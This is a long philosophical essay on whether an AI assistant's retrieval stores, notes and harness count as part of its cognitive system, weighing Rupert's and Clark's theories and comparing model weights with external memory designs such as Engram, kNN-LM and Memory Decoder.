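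The result also depends on how finely we divide behaviour. Rupert mentions a scheme with eleven types of task, but he prefers finer divisions and leaves the final list to future research. If we divide policy questions into refunds, delivery, warranties and staff holidays, the narrow version's totals become 46 for each kind of layer and 40 for the store. If we instead divide coding into ten programming languages, the totals become 34 for each kind of layer and 10 for the store.

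A store that contributed to 95% of answers in every category would do as well as the layers under any of these schemes, with 40 appearances each in the original four categories. An assistant that consults its notes on nearly every request might come close. Rupert's admission about the iPhone would then apply, and he would have to count the notes as part of the system. His theory therefore gives no reason to exclude all retrieval stores, though it does count against narrow ones.

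### Passing inputs and background conditions

Klein (2010) admired Rupert's book in *Critical Notice*, but Rupert reports that Klein made two objections to the measure. One was that executive control, the processes that keep a person on task and suppress competing responses, contributes to many tasks but need not be frequently active together with any particular set of mechanisms. Rupert replies that the measure doesn't require this. Almost any mechanism that contributes to writing does so alongside executive control, so the probability that executive control is contributing, given that one of these mechanisms is, is high. Many such high probabilities are enough, even though the reverse probabilities are low. The network's layers are secure members of the assistant's system for the same reason.

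Klein's other objection concerned things that are always present, such as oxygen, which might seem to qualify as part of a cognitive system because it contributes to everything a person does. Rupert excludes oxygen because its contribution isn't distinctive, since it supports digestion just as much as thought. Light is harder to exclude because it contributes to vision in a way that it doesn't contribute to digestion. Rupert answers that a cognitive system consists of lasting, individual mechanisms that contribute repeatedly, or are in a position to, whereas each bit of light affects a person only once.

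The assistant depends on electricity as a person depends on oxygen. The user's message is more like light, because it arrives, affects the conversation and doesn't come back, while the policy store remains available for later questions. Rupert's theory therefore distinguishes the store from the message, which both Clark's appeal to coupling and the mutual manipulability test had trouble doing.

However, many assistants have a standing instruction, a fixed text that the harness places before every conversation. It contributes repeatedly and to every form of behaviour, so it would do better on Rupert's measure than the policy store. Rupert could deny that text is a mechanism, but then a stored paragraph isn't one either, and the candidate has to be the search together with the records it searches. The harness is a mechanism on any reasonable view, and it contributes to every answer because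 it assembles every input. The measure therefore already extends the system beyond the weights, unless the harness's contribution isn't distinctive.

### Systems that grow and shrink

According to Clark, people solve problems with whatever mix of internal and external resources lets them do so with little effort. A person's cognitive system therefore grows when she picks up a pen and shrinks when she puts it down. *Finding the Mind* (Clark 2010) questions why persistence and integration should matter as much as Rupert thinks.

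He first suggests that Rupert's measure could exclude parts of the brain. Some psychologists think the mind consists largely of modules, specialised systems that work in relative isolation. If they are right, many modules might take part in too few tasks to qualify, and the cognitive system would shrink to almost nothing. Rupert answers that mechanisms can contribute together without interacting, just as two people can regularly give to the same charity without meeting. Even if speech and vision were isolated from each other, both would contribute whenever people talked about what they saw.

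This reply deals with isolated modules but not with modules that have a narrow use. A module that only recognised faces might do no better than a special-purpose tool. If mechanisms needn't interact, it also doesn't matter to the measure whether the model or the app starts a search in a retrieval system, so the agency problem that Smart and colleagues found in Digital Andy is no reason to exclude its store.

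Clark's other argument is about an imaginary creature called Metamorpho, which grows and loses legs, wings, eyes and ears as needed. It can build them around wood, metal or plastic. Only its trunk lasts throughout its life, and the trunk can't perceive or move around on its own. A biologist might study the trunk if the creature had trouble growing new parts. For most purposes, though, we would treat the whole creature, with its current limbs and eyes, as the physical agent. Clark thinks human minds may be like this, and that cognitive science should study both how brains recruit resources and the temporary wholes that result.

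A modern assistant resembles Metamorpho more closely than a person does. The harness might connect the network to a code interpreter for one request and to the policy store for the next. An engineer who wants to know why the assistant misreads long documents may need to study the network alone, but a member of staff deals with whatever combination of components is answering her.

Rupert can accept all these facts and still say that the lasting system manages the temporary resources. Clark concedes that we readily treat Metamorpho as one creature because we can see a single body, and that mental unity is much harder to inspect. He also doubts that science can straightforwardly settle which parts of what produces intelligent behaviour should count as cognitive. Given these concessions, Clark has a good case for describing temporary wholes when that is useful, but not for saying that Rupert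 is mistaken to describe the same events as a lasting system using tools.

### Brains that change with age

De Brigard (2017), in *Cognitive systems and the changing brain*, objects that Rupert's account can't accommodate the way brains change. As people age, they come to perform some tasks with areas nearer the front of the brain, and their performance may stay the same. De Brigard argues that an account of cognitive systems must allow mechanisms to change while function remains stable. In *Dynamic Cognitive Systems*, he outlines his own proposal, which describes a cognitive system as a neural network with time as one of its parameters.

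Rupert replies that he never claimed that a person has one fixed set of mechanisms for each task, or even a single cognitive system fixed for life. His measure uses probabilities, so it allows for the same person performing the same task in different ways. He also rejects De Brigard's claim that the measure depends only on how often mechanisms are used, because a conditional probability can be high even when the events are rare. For example, Rupert has seen the band Yes only twice, but the singer Jon Anderson was there both times, so in his experience the probability of seeing Anderson at a Yes concert is 1.

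To show that disused mechanisms soon drop out, Rupert imagines a mechanism that regularly works with twelve others. Counting only pairs, it appears in 24 high-probability entries, two for each of the twelve. After an age-related shift, the others work without it. The probability that it contributes, given that one of the others does, then falls towards zero, so it appears in only 12 high-probability entries.

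Rupert accepts that part of the objection still holds. A person's actual history may contain too few events, or events from before her brain changed. He therefore amends the measure to include what each mechanism would contribute in realistic situations that haven't occurred. A mechanism that has lost the connections it needs would then fall from 24 appearances to 0, while one that is still ready for use would keep its place.

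With this amendment, a store that the shop disconnects is no longer part of the system, however many years the assistant has used it, and a newly connected store can count before its first search. The amendment also fills in the undefined entries in the narrow version of the policy example. The store has never helped with coding, but it probably would if a programmer asked about the rules on customer data. Including such possibilities for all the other tasks moves the totals from 16 and 10 towards 28 and 25. The change that Rupert needs for ageing brains therefore makes one-way dependence matter more.

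### A store for a single task

Suppose an agent has to check one order against a supplier's 300-page manual. It indexes the manual, searches the index 40 times, reports a mistake in the order and deletes the index. Under Clark's version of the parity principle, which includes the qualification "for that time", the index can be part of the agent's cognitive process while the task lasts. Rupert would exclude it because it contributed to only one task.

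Rupert has a separate argument for requiring cognitive systems to last. The philosopher Robert Wilson, who reviewed the 2009 book, sets out its premises:

1. Much successful research in psychology presupposes human cognitive systems that last for a certain length of time.
2. The causal tests that defenders of the extended view use to identify systems pick out ones that last for less time than this.
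3. Identifying cognitive systems in such a short-lived way would undermine that research.

Every cognitive system may have some appropriate lifespan, but Wilson suspects that the argument wrongly infers from this that one lifespan is appropriate for all of them. He adds that the argument assumes that extended systems rarely last long enough, which is part of what is in dispute. Wilson and Clark had earlier distinguished one-off, repeatable and semi-permanent extended systems, and Wilson concedes that Rupert may be right to reject the one-off systems.

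This matters little for the deleted index. Even if the index took part in the agent's thinking, few people would call it the agent's memory, because nothing in it was available before or after the task. But a critic needs to specify what must last. Rupert requires lasting mechanisms, not lasting states, so he can count a model's activations as cognitive. They last for a fraction of a second, but they are states of a network that remains.

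### One store, several models

Many models can use the same store of plain text without any change to it. For example, the shop's chat assistant and email system both use the same files. This makes the store seem like a public library, which many people use but which isn't part of any of their minds.

However, the store can't be excluded just because it is shared, since many assistants also share weights. A developer may serve thousands of companies with copies of one model, and each company adds its own instructions and documents. If something available to several systems couldn't be part of any of them, the weights would be excluded too. Rupert's measure applies to one subject at a time, so the same store could count as part of both the chat assistant and the email system. That is odd for anyone who thinks of cognitive systems as separate individuals, but it is no odder for stores than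 for weights.

Clark's account raises a different doubt about interchangeable stores. He calls it crucial that the brain alters its routines to make increasingly fluent use of the resources around it. Only this mutual fitting, he thinks, justifies treating a temporary combination as a new cognitive whole. The shop's models have fixed weights, so using the policy store doesn't alter them. Their training prepared them to use documents in general, not this store, and either model would work just as well with a competitor's policies. By Clark's standard, an interchangeable store is therefore a weaker candidate than a notebook Otto has relied on for years. A retriever that a developer has trained together with its model would be a stronger candidate. Rupert's measure does not capture this difference, because it counts only how often mechanisms contribute together.

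### A memory that outlasts its model

Now suppose that the shop's manager has used a personal assistant for thirty months. It saves notes about her suppliers, her past decisions and how she likes reports written. The provider replaced the model with a newer one after ten months and again after twenty, but kept the notes each time. The assistant can still report that she stopped buying from a certain supplier in the first month, although the weights that produced that note are no longer in use.

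In this case the store has lasted three times as long as any one model's weights. To apply Rupert's measure with invented numbers, suppose that the harness contributes to every answer, the notes to 90% of them, and each model to a third. To keep the sum short, it includes only pairs, as Rupert's did for the ageing brain, and covers one form of behaviour.

| Mechanism | Appearances, counting all thirty months | Appearances, counting what would contribute today |
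|---|---|---|
| Harness | 5 | 4 |
| Notes | 5 | 4 |
| Current model | 2 | 4 |
| Each retired model | 2 | 0 |

The harness and the notes are present throughout the thirty months, while the models are used one at a time, and the probability of any particular model, given the notes, is a third. On the original measure, which relies on actual history, the notes and the harness are therefore the lasting system, and the models are temporary contributors. This is the reverse of the critic's view, in which a lasting model reads temporary text. The amended measure includes the current model, but it also includes the notes.

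It would be strange to conclude that the notes do the thinking, because the models wrote every sentence and the notes can't answer anything without a model. The measure doesn't capture this because it records only whether a mechanism contributed, not how much or in what way. Clark's imaginary creature has a similar structure, since its trunk lasts longest but can't perceive or move by itself. But the trunk grows the creature's new parts, while the provider, rather than the notes, brings in a new model.

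The manager could say that she has had three assistants, each of which inherited its predecessor's notes, or that she has had one assistant whose parts have changed. The ageing brains that De Brigard describes lend the second description some support, because they show that a system can change its mechanisms and keep its function. But a brain changes gradually, and many of its mechanisms stay in use throughout. Replacing a model changes everything that generates the answers in a single step, and the new model may write differently, reason better or misinterpret a note that the old one had interpreted correctly.

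She doesn't have to accept either description. In a person, the organism both lasts longest and does the thinking, so Rupert never has to choose between these two marks of a cognitive system. In the manager's assistant, the notes last longer than the part that generates the answers, so a critic would be mistaken to exclude them as temporary. It would be better to argue that the notes don't generate answers, but that argument no longer depends on persistence.

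### Agent memory as an aid to the model

The embedded view offers a simpler account of the manager's notes, as an aid that each model uses in turn. *Externalization in LLM Agents* develops such an account from Donald Norman's idea of a cognitive artifact, an object that helps people by changing the task they face. A shopping list, for example, saves the shopper from having to remember what to buy, without enlarging her memory.

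The review applies the idea to a software agent that has to add a feature to a large program. Without outside help, the model must keep the program's structure, the team's conventions and the state of the work in its prompt. With outside help, stored project notes supply the background, written procedures guide the work, and the harness orders the steps and checks the results. The model may be the same in both cases, but its task is different. In general, outside structures help a model do more with the abilities it already has.

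This sounds like the embedded view, but the review doesn't explicitly endorse it. It cites Clark and Chalmers for the idea that intelligence is no longer located in the model alone, and treats the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice that affects performance. But it states that it does not adopt extended cognition's stronger claims about what the system consists of.

The embedded view explains why a new model in the manager's assistant can carry on where the old one stopped. The provider gave it the same notes, so it faces much the same task. This explanation doesn't require a single thinker to have survived both replacements. That is an advantage over the extended view, whose defenders have to say whether the whole assistant is still the same cognitive system, and why.

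The embedded view, however, needs a reason for calling the model the user and the notes the aid. This is easy to justify for Otto, who existed before his notebook and would still exist if he lost it. The current model, by contrast, arrived after twenty months of notes, and the provider will probably replace it before deleting the notes. The model still counts as the user because it interprets the notes and decides what to write, and this difference in function doesn't depend on how long the notes last.

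## Possible differences in kind between weights and stores

The manager's notes and her current model have different functions, but a critic could also look for a difference in how weights and stores are built. Each weight contributes to many facts and gets its value from training, and removing many weights damages the model. The shop's refund paragraph is a separate record that somebody typed, and the model runs well without it. If any of these contrasts is a difference in kind, it should separate all weights from all stores. Engineers have built several memory systems that mix features of the two, which makes them good tests of whether any contrast does so.

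### Spread-out parameters and separate entries

The most visible difference is that a store keeps its facts in separate entries, while a network spreads each fact over many weights.

However, a large part of the network performs a calculation that looks a lot like searching a store. A feed-forward layer takes in a vector x and computes

FF(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here each kᵢ and vᵢ is a list of weights, and f is a simple function that, in many models, turns negative numbers into zero. The layer compares x with every kᵢ, called a key, and adds up the corresponding values vᵢ, with larger contributions from those whose keys match x better. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) points out that an earlier design, called a neural memory, does almost the same calculation, except that it scales the matches to add up to one. The paper conjectures that each key responds to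 a pattern in the text and that its value favours the tokens that usually follow that pattern.

A layer typically has four times as many of these entries as x has numbers, so a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers would have 16,384 entries per layer. Even a layer of this form with random weights has entries in the mathematical sense, so the formula doesn't show that the entries mean anything. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that people can interpret them nearly as well as the output of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train to pick out meaningful patterns in activations. Even so, one fact may depend on many entries in many layers.

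Some networks have entries that are separate in a stronger sense. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) describes a layer with several million keys and values, all trained weights. For each query, the layer uses only the k most similar keys and their values. If k is 2 and the query's similarity scores with four keys are 3, 2, 0 and −1, the layer ignores the last two keys, converts the scores 3 and 2 into shares of 0.73 and 0.27, and outputs 0.73v₁ + 0.27v₂, where v₁ and v₂ are the values paired with the first two keys. In an earlier version, described in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019), each training input changes only a handful of entries. A 12-layer network with one such memory outperformed a 24-layer network without one and ran twice as fast.

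Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, go further with Engram, a memory from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University. It works roughly like this:

1. Software takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text so far, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. Several hash functions, which are fixed formulas that turn text into position numbers, convert each short sequence into positions in large tables of vectors.
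3. The network joins the vectors at those positions together and compares the result with its activations for the current token. This gives a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the looked-up information doesn't suit the context.
4. The network scales the looked-up information by this number, adds it to its activations and carries on.

In Cheng and colleagues' examples, this number is high at the end of fixed phrases such as "Alexander the Great". An ordinary network has to work out such phrases layer by layer. In one case they cite, a model's state for the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" first represented a country, then a royal title, and only at the sixth layer Diana herself. In a model with Engram, the activations at layer 5 most resembled those at about layer 12 of a comparison model.

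The two models each had 26.7 billion weights and used the same number of them for each token, but one had 5.7 billion of its weights in Engram's tables. The model with the tables scored 60.4% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 57.4% for the other, and 55.9% on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 50.9%.

The positions depend only on the text, so software can fetch the vectors before the network needs them. Cheng and colleagues kept a table of 100 billion weights in a computer's ordinary memory instead of on the graphics processor that ran the network. This slowed a model of 8 billion weights by 2.8%, from 6,316 tokens a second to 6,140.

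Engram has separate entries and a look-up procedure, and it can be kept on separate hardware. But gradient descent set every number in its tables while training the rest of the network. A critic who uses separate entries to distinguish stores from weights has to place these tables outside the model, which is odd because they hold more than a fifth of the model's trained weights.

The critic could narrow the contrast by saying that each entry in a store holds one item that a person can read and change. This distinguishes the refund paragraph from an entry in Engram, where unrelated phrases can share a position and a person cannot read the vector. But the test is then whether people can read the entry, and it is hard to see why being readable would make information less a part of a system's memory.

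### Learned by gradient descent or copied in

Weights and stores may also differ in how they acquire information. Training adds information to weights through many small corrections, whereas a person or program copies a record into a store in one step. This difference can only be about how the information first took its present form, because every running copy of a model also gets its weights from a copied file.

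Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, built a store that a model can use without any further training, in a system called kNN-LM (the k-nearest-neighbour language model). They ran a trained model once over a large text. For every token, they saved a pair consisting of the model's activations for the text leading up to it, as a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the token itself. When the model later has to predict a token, software finds the saved vectors nearest to its current activations. Each of these neighbours counts towards the token saved with it, and closer neighbours count for more. This produces a set of probabilities, p_kNN, which the system mixes with the model's own, p_LM:

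p = λ·p_kNN + (1 − λ)·p_LM

In one example, a passage about a New Zealand rugby team stops after saying that the team had a significant impact on "the". The next word is "development", and the model gives it a probability of 0.124. The training text contains a very similar sentence about the team's captain, so the neighbours give "development" a probability of 0.998. With λ at 0.25, the value that worked best on this collection of Wikipedia articles, the combined probability is 0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124, or about 0.34.

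Adding the store reduced the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.65 to 16.12. This is surprising because the store held only text the model had already trained on. Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether memorising the text in weights would do as well. They trained a second network until it could predict every token of the training text, then mixed its predictions with the original model's. On the validation text, adding the second network lowered perplexity by 0.1, while adding the store lowered it by 1.9.

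*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) found that combining two sets of activations from the network recovered 55% of the performance without any retrieval. The copied records therefore can't explain all of the gain, which weakens it as evidence that copied information does something that learned information can't. Researchers have since also trained networks to do what the store does.

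Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, and Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Decoder*, use much the same method. They build a store of the kNN-LM kind and record the probabilities it gives at each point in the training text, leaving out the entry for that exact point so that the search can't simply return the answer. Then they train a separate network to reduce

L = α·KL(p_kNN ‖ p_mem) + (1 − α)·(−log p_mem(correct token))

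The KL term measures how far the network's probabilities, p_mem, are from the store's. The other term is the usual error in predicting the next token. After training, the network replaces the store in the mixing formula, p = λ·p_mem + (1 − λ)·p_LM, and the system no longer needs the store.

By Wei and colleagues' figures, a store for 5 billion tokens takes up 40 terabytes, and their network takes up 4 gigabytes. Cao and colleagues compared both kinds of memory on four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, again with text from Wikipedia. These are the perplexities:

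| Model | Alone | With the store | With a network trained to imitate a store |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 24.89 | 15.62 | 13.36 |
| GPT-2 medium | 18.29 | 12.95 | 12.25 |
| GPT-2 large | 15.80 | 12.21 | 11.53 |
| GPT-2 XL | 14.39 | 11.30 | 10.93 |

The imitation did better than the store in every row. Some of its lead with the smaller models may come from being trained to imitate a store that used activations from GPT-2 XL.

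This network's information has a mixed origin, because gradient descent set its weights partly through ordinary next-token prediction and partly by making it match what a search through copied records returned. The store isn't purely copied either, since its vectors are activations of a trained network. Weights can also change without further training. Cheng and colleagues mention methods that write a new fact directly into a feed-forward layer. A critic could insist that only the last step matters, and that the imitating network is therefore inside the system while the store it replaced was outside. The critic would then have to explain why the same contribution, at the same place in the same formula, became part of the system's memory when engineers compressed it.

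The contrast is less clear than it looks even in ordinary training. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) treats any linear layer, one that multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W, as a function of its training examples. Each step of gradient descent adds to W the product of a correction eₜ and the input xₜ that the layer received at that step. The layer's output after training is therefore

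W·x = W₀·x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ · x)

where W₀ stands for the weights before training. The sum has the form of a key-value store with one entry per training step. The layer gives exactly the output that it would give if it had kept all its training inputs and compared each of them with the new one.

Training doesn't keep a list of the inputs and corrections that produced the weights. Suppose a layer with two weights, both starting at zero, gets the input (1, 0) with a correction of 3, and then the input (0, 1) with a correction of 5. Its weights are now (3, 5). A single step with the input (3, 5) and a correction of 1 would have produced the same weights, so nobody could tell from the weights which of these happened. An engineer who later wanted to remove only the effect of the input (0, 1) would need a separate record of it. This is a real difference between training and copying, but it concerns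 what survives of the original items, not how they arrived.

### Removing facts without removing abilities

If the shop deletes its retrieval store, the assistant can no longer state the refund policy, but it can still write good English and do arithmetic. A critic might say that the facts in a network's weights, unlike those in a store, can't be separated from general ability, because the same weights also support grammar and reasoning.

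In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried, from the start of training, to make a model's facts separable. They used another language model to mark the specific facts in each sentence, turn each fact into a database entry, and insert a look-up request into the text just before the fact. For example, a sentence saying that Napoleon was born on 15 August 1769 in Ajaccio yields the entry (Napoleon, birth date) → 15 August 1769. About 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia yielded 54.6 million entries.

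The main model then trains on the marked text, but the looked-up values don't count towards its error. It is therefore trained to make the right request and continue sensibly from the answer, but not to predict "1769" from its weights. When the finished model generates a request, software finds the closest match in the database and adds the value to the text.

These results are for a model of 382 million weights and a standard model of the same design, trained on the same text without look-ups:

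| Test | Standard model | Model with its database | Same model, database switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy of generated biographies | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Factual statements completed correctly | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |

The models trained with look-ups did about as well as standard ones on five tests of language understanding. Zhao and colleagues also tested deletion, using invented authors so that no model could have learned their details elsewhere. Removing some authors' entries from the database made the model statistically indistinguishable, on a standard test, from one that had never had those facts, without harming its other abilities. The best method of deleting facts by changing weights did some damage to the model's general usefulness.

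Even here the separation is incomplete. With its database switched off, the model still completed 38.5% of the factual statements, and Zhao and colleagues accept that some facts remain in its weights. It did worse than the standard model on that test, presumably because it had learned to rely on the database.

Some weights, however, are separable. Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram's output in a finished model without changing anything else. The model kept only 29–44% of its scores on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer. They warn that some of the damage may have occurred because the network had never run without Engram during training. Still, switching off these trained weights mainly impaired factual knowledge.

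The network in *Memory Decoder* is even easier to remove. Cao and colleagues attached a network with half a billion weights to models in Alibaba's Qwen family that had between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. It improved their predictions of specialised text without changing their weights, and the models only had to divide text into the same tokens. In the follow-up, *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), a removable memory network of 6.9 billion weights enabled a model of 410 million to outperform one of 12 billion from the same family. The memory network was about 17 times the size of the model it was attached to, and the two together had 39% fewer weights than the 12-billion-weight model.

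Separability therefore depends on how developers arrange the training, and both weights and stores can be more or less separable. It is also a doubtful reason for excluding something from a mind. People with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain can lose the ability to form new memories of events while keeping their language and general intelligence, but we still count the hippocampus as having been part of their memory.

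### Reading a fact and computing with it

In the shop's system, a fact from the store reaches the network as text in its context window, while a fact in the weights is part of the calculation the network performs on that text. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that text in the context has exactly the same effect on a network's output as a certain change to its weights, which casts doubt on how fundamental this difference in route is.

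Their result concerns a transformer block, the unit that most language models repeat many times. A block consists of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. For the current token x, let A(C, x) be the attention layer's output when the context C is present, and A(x) its output when C is missing. The feed-forward layer begins by multiplying this output by a grid of weights W. Dherin and colleagues look for a change ΔW that makes up for the missing context, so that

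(W + ΔW)·A(x) = W·A(C, x)

The smallest change that does this is

ΔW = (W·δA)·A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖², where δA = A(C, x) − A(x)

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) confirms this. A(x)ᵀ·A(x) equals ‖A(x)‖² and cancels the denominator, which leaves W·δA, the contribution of the context. ΔW has rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

The proof makes some assumptions:

- A(x) must not be zero, since the formula divides by its squared length.
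- The part of the block after attention must start by multiplying its input by a weight matrix. The proof makes the result of this multiplication the same in both cases, so everything that follows is the same too.
- In a real transformer, a skip connection also carries the attention layer's output past the feed-forward layer. The block then needs a second change, which adds δA to a fixed vector in its final step, and a stack of blocks needs both changes in every block.

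Dherin and colleagues confirmed the result in a 10-layer network trained on linear regression, the problem of fitting a straight-line rule to example points. Each layer's output with the context differed by about 0.000001 from its output without the context but with changed weights. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the same kind of rank-1 weight change and tests it on the same sort of problem. These networks are small and the tasks are simple, but the equality follows from algebra and doesn't depend on them.

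The equivalence between reading a text and changing the weights holds for any text and any weights, even the random weights of an untrained network. It therefore applies to the customer's message as well as the refund paragraph, and it can't show that the model has learned either one or that either is part of its memory. The weight change is also hypothetical. As Dherin and colleagues stress, the computer never carries it out, and the output is the same as it would have been if the weights had changed.

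Most importantly, ΔW depends on the current token. Suppose that W doubles the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone. For a token x, let A(x) be (1, 0) and A(C, x) be (1, 2). W gives (2, 2) with the context and (2, 0) without it, so the formula gives a ΔW that adds twice the first number to the second. For another token y in the same context, let A(y) be (0, 1) and A(C, y) be (3, 1). W now gives (6, 1) with the context and (0, 1) without it. The ΔW calculated for x has no effect here, because the first number is zero. Instead, y needs a ΔW that adds six times the second number to the first.

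While the model writes a reply about refunds, the paragraph acts like a new set of weight changes for each token. When the reply is complete, W is unchanged. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single fixed change can represent a context exactly. They can approximate a context with the fixed change that best fits a sample of queries. In a one-block network doing linear regression, this worked better on new queries as the sample grew from 1 to 100. If someone did this successfully with the refund paragraph and saved the result, the rule would actually be in the weights, but the shop's system doesn't take that step.

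Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, is an intermediate case. The effect of the context on a token is a matrix, built from the context, multiplied by the token's query vector. The matrix is the same for every token that has this context, so it resembles a set of weights that lasts only as long as the conversation. But ΔW still depends on the token, because it also contains a term calculated from the query.

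Recall from weights also has a temporary part, since the activations that bring out a fact disappear after use. The lasting part is in W in one case and in the stored paragraph in the other. The equivalence therefore covers only how information acts while in use, and the lasting parts still differ.

Some stores don't use the route through the context window, which is another problem for a critic who relies on that route. In kNN-LM, the records never enter the window, because the system mixes their contribution directly into the output probabilities. By this test, the shop's store is outside the model, but a kNN-LM store with billions of entries might not be.

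### Dependence in one direction

The model can answer many questions without the refund paragraph, but the paragraph can't help answer a customer unless some model reads it. This resembles the point that the model interprets the manager's notes and decides what to write. If the dependence runs in only one direction, it may mark the boundary between a thinker and what it uses.

Like a retrieval store, a file of weights on a disk does nothing by itself. A program that matches the network's design has to load it and carry out the multiplications. So to be fair, we should compare weights and their program with a store and its search software. A store with search software can find the relevant paragraph for a question, although it can't write a reply.

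Many weights can't work alone either. Engram's tables produce nothing without the rest of the network. The memory network that Wei and colleagues trained takes the language model's activations as its input, so it can't run without them. The one in *Memory Decoder* processes text itself and could predict the next token alone, though Cao and colleagues use it to assist another model. If being unable to work alone put a component outside the model, Engram's tables would be outside it, while the detachable network in *Memory Decoder* might be inside.

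The tables also depend on the network more than the refund paragraph does. No other model could use Engram's vectors without further training, but any model that handles English could use the paragraph, as could the shop's staff. The paragraph lacks a close fit with one particular system more than it lacks the ability to work alone.

Brains contain dependence of this kind too. The visual area V4, which contains the neuron in Clark's joke, gets most of its information through earlier visual areas. Severe damage to those areas leaves V4 with little to process, while a person with damage around V4 can lose colour vision but still see shapes and movement. V4 is part of the visual system despite this dependence. Wei and colleagues mention a division between language and memory in the brain as an inspiration for their design, but they offer it as an analogy, not as evidence about where a mind ends.

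A stored paragraph does no processing, whereas V4 does, and a critic could call this a difference in kind. But the search does process information, since it compares vectors and selects what the model will read. Inga's belief about the museum is also inactive while she is asleep. Holding information is different from interpreting it, and the network does nearly all of the interpreting in the shop's system. This is a good reason to say that the store doesn't think by itself, which Clark accepts. To conclude that the store is outside cognition, the critic would also need to claim that only the part that interprets can belong to the thinker, and the examples from the brain count against that.

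Training can also make the dependence between network and store less one-sided. Without its database, Zhao and colleagues' model was worse at completing factual statements than a standard model that had never had one. Taking this kind of training further could produce a network that is nearly useless for factual work without its store.

### A matter of degree and an arbitrary line

The five differences don't divide these designs in the same way:

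| Memory | Separate entries? | Trained by gradient descent? | General ability mostly survives removal? | Acts through the context window? | Can predict text alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model's ordinary feed-forward layers | Only in the mathematical sense | Yes | No | No | No |
| Engram's tables | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The network in *Memory Decoder* | Only in the mathematical sense | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
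| The store in kNN-LM | Yes | Its vectors come from a trained network, its tokens are copied | Yes | No | No |
| The shop's refund documents | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Being trained by gradient descent is the property that comes closest to distinguishing weights from stores, but partly by definition, because "weights" means the numbers that training adjusts. On some theories of content, a history of training could affect whether a state represents anything. Even then, someone would have to explain why all of a system's memory must have that history.

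If weights and stores differ only in degree, a line between them need not be arbitrary, because a graded property can have natural gaps. For example, the ratio of the mass of an object orbiting the sun to the combined mass of everything else near its orbit could take any value. But each of the eight planets greatly outweighs its neighbours, Pluto does not, and no known object falls in between, so astronomers have a natural place to draw a line. Rupert's measure of how often mechanisms contribute together relies on gaps in the same way.

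The shop's refund documents also differ greatly from its model's weights. A weight in a feed-forward layer may contribute to answers on thousands of subjects, while a paragraph in the refund documents affects answers about refunds. An engineer who has to delete a customer's data can quickly remove a record from a store but may have to retrain the model to remove the same data from its weights, so she has a reason to treat the two differently.

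But the gap between planets and smaller objects persists because a sufficiently massive body sweeps up or throws out most of what is near its orbit, which removes intermediate cases. The gap between weights and stores, by contrast, may exist mostly because engineers built the two extremes first. Cheng and colleagues compared different ways of dividing a fixed number of weights between Engram and a network's experts, its specialised feed-forward blocks. Giving Engram about a fifth of those weights produced a lower prediction error (1.7109) than giving all of them to the experts (1.7248), but giving Engram too much made the error rise again. If mixtures work best, developers have a reason to fill the gap. However, the experiment compared two kinds of trained weights, so it provides little evidence about stores of plain text.

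A more plausible natural division between weights and stores comes from how gradient descent combines training examples. It adds the effects of many examples into the same numbers without keeping a separate record of each, so nobody can recover or delete one example's contribution from the weights alone. By this standard, ordinary layers, Engram and *Memory Decoder* belong in one group, because even an Engram entry combines the effects of every passage that led to it during training. The kNN-LM store, Zhao and colleagues' database and the shop's documents belong in the other, because they keep items separate. This division sorts the designs better than any of the five earlier differences, and better engineering won't easily remove the reason for it.

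Merging still doesn't quite distinguish weights from stores. An agent that periodically rewrites a hundred old notes as a one-page summary in plain English, then deletes the originals, also merges its records beyond recovery. Merging doesn't obviously distinguish what is cognitive from what isn't, either. A critic could argue that real memory merges what it takes in, since human memory seems to do a good deal of this. But Inga's knowledge of one museum's address would be no less a memory if a surgeon could somehow remove it without changing anything else.
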